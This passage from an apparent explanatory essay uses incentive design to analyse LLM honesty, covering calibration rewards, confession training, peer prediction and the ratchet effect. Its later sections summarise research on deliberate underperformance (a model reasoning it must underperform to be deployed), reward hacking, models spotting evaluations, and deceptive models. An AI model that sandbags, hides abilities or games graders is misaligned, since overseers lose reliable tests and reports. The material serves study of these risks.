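OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Unlike training rewards, benchmark scores influence models indirectly, through developers who choose data and methods that do well on the benchmarks. Developers can also resist this influence, as gpt-5-thinking-mini's high abstention rate shows.

Benchmarks may not be the main source of the incentive either. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their judgements inherit the preference. New scoring rules for benchmarks would not remove this bias.

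Stating a rule also doesn't ensure that a model follows it well. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models in the *Nature* study scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain every time. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. To respond optimally, a model needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right as well as an incentive to act on it.

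The *Nature* paper acknowledges that real users rarely state a threshold. The right one depends on the stakes, since a wrong figure for a lift's capacity does more harm than a misremembered acronym. Grading answers as correct, wrong or absent also ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess". A trainer can still reward abstention during training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

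### Asking the model for a probability

An abstention shows only that the model's confidence is below some threshold. The trainer can ask for the confidence itself and score it. A proper scoring rule is one under which stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is a common example. If the model states confidence q, the trainer deducts (q − a)², where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected deduction is

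> p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
> = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest at q = p. Other natural rules don't have this property. If the trainer deducted the absolute difference between q and a, a model that was 70 per cent sure would lose 0.42 on average by saying so and only 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can give an answer it knows to be wrong, state zero confidence and lose nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by adding a point for a correct answer. The reward becomes a − (q − a)², where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the model thinks its answer has probability p of being correct and honestly states q = p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The model therefore does best to give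 the answer it thinks most likely to be correct and state its true confidence in it.

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score here. The logarithmic score adds ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest model that is 50 per cent sure has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the model's confidence is below about 65 per cent. Damani and colleagues show that any bounded proper scoring rule works if the reward for correctness is large enough.

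The combined reward is closely related to paying for abstention. Suppose the model states q, and the trainer then draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1. If q exceeds t, the answer stands and earns a. Otherwise the model abstains and earns t. Averaged over the thresholds, the reward is

> qa + (1 − q²)/2 = ½[1 + a − (q − a)²],

which is the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, apart from a constant and a change of scale. This is the revelation principle's construction, with the model's confidence as the reported type.

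### What the extra score does in training

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers.

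| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on those datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

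Adding the Brier score nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On mathematics problems, a model trained in the same way had a calibration error of 0.10 and an accuracy of 72.7 per cent, compared with 0.26 and 72.9 per cent under the correctness reward. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since prompting the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

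A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. If it was right 62 per cent of the time and stated 62 per cent confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be zero. A better test is how often a correct answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA, the rate was 69 per cent for the model trained with the Brier score and 50 per cent, the same as chance, for the model trained with the correctness reward alone. In mathematics, the Brier-trained model reached 67 per cent, but a separate confidence model reached 78 per cent.

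Calibration also transferred only partly to new subjects, where the error remained at 0.21. On unfamiliar questions, the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers, totalling more than 100 per cent. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), builds on the same combined reward.

### A separate reward for admitting misconduct

Trainers would like a model to report not only its confidence in an answer but also when it has broken a rule or exploited a flaw in the grader. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described training models to write a "confession" after the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that they kept the reward for honesty in the confession separate from the reward for the task.

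An incentive constraint shows why the separation matters. Suppose a model has cheated and earned the full task reward of 1. A confession that the judge accepts as honest earns another 1. If the model denies cheating, the judge detects the lie with probability c and gives the confession no reward.

| Rule | Reward for admitting | Expected reward for denying |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward unaffected by the confession | 2 | 2 − c |
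| Task reward cancelled if the model admits or the judge detects the lie | 1 | 2 − 2c |

When the task and the report earn separate rewards, the model does better by admitting than by lying whenever the judge has any chance of detecting a lie. If the model loses its task reward by admitting, honesty is a best response only if the judge detects at least half of all lies.

However, the separation does not change the incentive to cheat. A model that cheats and admits it earns 2, while one that makes an honest attempt, fails and says so earns 1. Confessions therefore help developers find misconduct, but they must prevent it by other means, such as repairing the grader.

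*Split Personality Training* reports that the confessions had low false negative rates, meaning they rarely failed to disclose misbehaviour. A full assessment also needs the rate of false confessions, because a model that confessed to everything would have no false negatives. Confessions can't reveal misconduct that the model doesn't recognise as such. Both rewards also train the same weights, so training for honesty could in theory affect task performance. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest behaviour in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer.

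### When no reward covers the admission

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied how often a model admits its failures when the reward depends only on the task. They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to report its failures, then trained it to combine four numbers into a given total, in 20 separate runs differing only in their random seeds. By the end, the model solved between 34 and 49 per cent of problems, depending on the run, and admitted between 26 and 90 per cent of its failures. The admission rate ended higher than it started in half the runs and lower in the other half.

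The bilevel program would lead us to expect this, since policies that solve equally many problems are tied whether or not they admit their failures. Very small disturbances can then determine the outcome. The researchers kept the seed fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of training examples, which alters the rounding of numbers. Admission rates across six such versions ranged from 19 to 85 per cent. Smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show such a large spread.

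A task reward can also discourage admissions by accident. An admission of failure appears only in failed responses, and the training algorithm makes the whole failed response less likely, including the honest sentence at the end. Shielding that sentence from the task reward resembles the separation in OpenAI's design. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points on average, although larger follow-up tests didn't show that it made the runs reliably more alike.

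Rewarding admissions directly can work only while the model still makes some, because training reinforces only the responses the model samples. Feng and colleagues instead applied a KL penalty to failed responses. This cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 19 to 9 percentage points in the small model and from 28 to 9 in a 7-billion-parameter model. The small model solved fewer problems as a result, while the larger one solved slightly more.

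### Scoring reports against each other

All these rewards need someone to check the answer or the account at least some of the time. Peer prediction does without this by scoring each report according to how well it helps to predict other agents' reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another's. If A is the answer being scored and B is the answer to be predicted, A earns

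> ln Pr(B given A) − ln Pr(B).

For example, suppose both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely. Two models each reach the right answer 80 per cent of the time, independently, so they agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. When an honest model answers "yes", the expert raises its estimate that the other will answer "yes" from 50 to 68 per cent. The honest model earns ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 when they agree and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 when they don't, for an average of 0.07. An uninformative answer leaves the expert's estimate unchanged and earns 0. If a model reverses its answer while the expert still expects honesty, it agrees with the other only 32 per cent of the time and earns −0.21 on average.

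Honesty is therefore a best response if the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues state the general result that, for agents with the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher payoff. They also prove an approximate version for agents with different prior beliefs, if the pool of models and experts is large and varied enough.

However, other equilibria can earn the models equally high scores. If both models reverse their answers and the expert knows it, the answers remain equally informative and the scores don't change. Truth-telling is a dominant strategy under the scoring rule in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), but there too, consistently relabelled answers earn the same score. Qiu and colleagues also prove their guarantees only for one model deviating alone, and leave collusion as an open problem.

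Honesty here means reporting the answer the model reached, even if it is wrong. If two models learned the same misconception from the same text, peer prediction rewards both for repeating it.

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which recovered most of the loss. The expert used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Using that same model, or a 7-billion-parameter one, to judge answer quality directly worked less well. In separate evaluation tests, direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the expert.

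These results are encouraging for cases where the trained model is stronger than its overseers. But the answers for the training experiment came from four copies of the same model, and the researchers had told only one of them to deceive. The honest majority gave the expert something reliable to predict. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if most of the copies had learned the same deception.

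### Hiding ability from a designer who will use it

So far, we have assumed that a report affects only the reward for that report, but it may also change the terms the agent faces later. Economists call the resulting problem the ratchet effect. For example, a factory may produce less than it could because a good year would raise the next year's quota.

In the earlier example, the producer's cost per unit is either 1 or 2, and the incentive-compatible menu is ten units for 16 or six units for 12. A low-cost producer gains 6 from either order. Suppose there is a second round in which the buyer uses what the first revealed. After the larger order, the buyer knows that the cost is 1 and pays only 10 for ten units. After the smaller order, the buyer again offers 12 for six units.

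| Low-cost producer's first order | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten units, which reveals the low cost | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Six units, which hides it | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The low-cost producer now hides its ability. The buyer could make up for the lost gain in round 2 by offering 22 for the larger order, but a high-cost producer could then make the ten units for 20, keep 2 and turn down the second order, so the producer's choice would no longer reveal its cost. If the buyer can commit to offering the original menu in both rounds, a low-cost producer gains 12 either way, so honesty is again a best response.

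A developer who tests a model for dangerous abilities is in a position similar to the buyer's. If the model shows such an ability, the developer may retrain it, restrict it or decide not to release it. A promise to ignore the result would remove the incentive to hide the ability, but would also defeat the purpose of the test.

### Does the ratchet effect apply to models?

The producer hides its cost only because it cares about the second round. Suppose the buyer pays 17 for the larger order in round 1, and the producer weights the second round by δ. Revealing the cost is worth 7 to the producer and hiding it is worth 6 + 6δ, so the producer hides it only if δ exceeds 1/6.

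Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a response only for its score in the same episode, which corresponds to δ = 0. A response that gives up reward now to influence later training earns a lower score than one that doesn't, so training makes it less likely. On this view, the ratchet effect shouldn't arise from the training reward itself.

A model could still hold back on a test of ability if it had acquired a goal that extends beyond the episode, a possibility the last two sections left open. Such tests often carry no reward, so even a small concern for the future could then be enough to make it hold back. The model would also need to distinguish tests from training, where holding back would reduce its reward. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which models distinguished transcripts of evaluations from ordinary conversations with high sensitivity.

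They also review experiments on deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. In one, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it did so on questions it otherwise answered correctly. Another experiment was more like the two-round example. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research, then told it that developers would not deploy it if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model did worse with this warning than without it, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

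In both experiments, the prompt gave the model a reason to underperform. The results show that a model can do so when given a reason, but give little evidence that training produces one. Summerfield and colleagues make a broader criticism of research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes, lacked adequate controls and read human intentions into animals' behaviour. They ask for clearer theories, proper control conditions and less use of words such as "understand" and "want" to describe models. They don't dismiss the risk, and say they want better evidence because scheming is possible.

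A developer can rely less on a model's willingness to show its ability by training a copy of it on the test and rewarding correct answers. If the copy quickly improves by far more than the training could have taught it, the original was probably holding back. As with admissions of failure, this works only if the copy sometimes gives its best answer during training.
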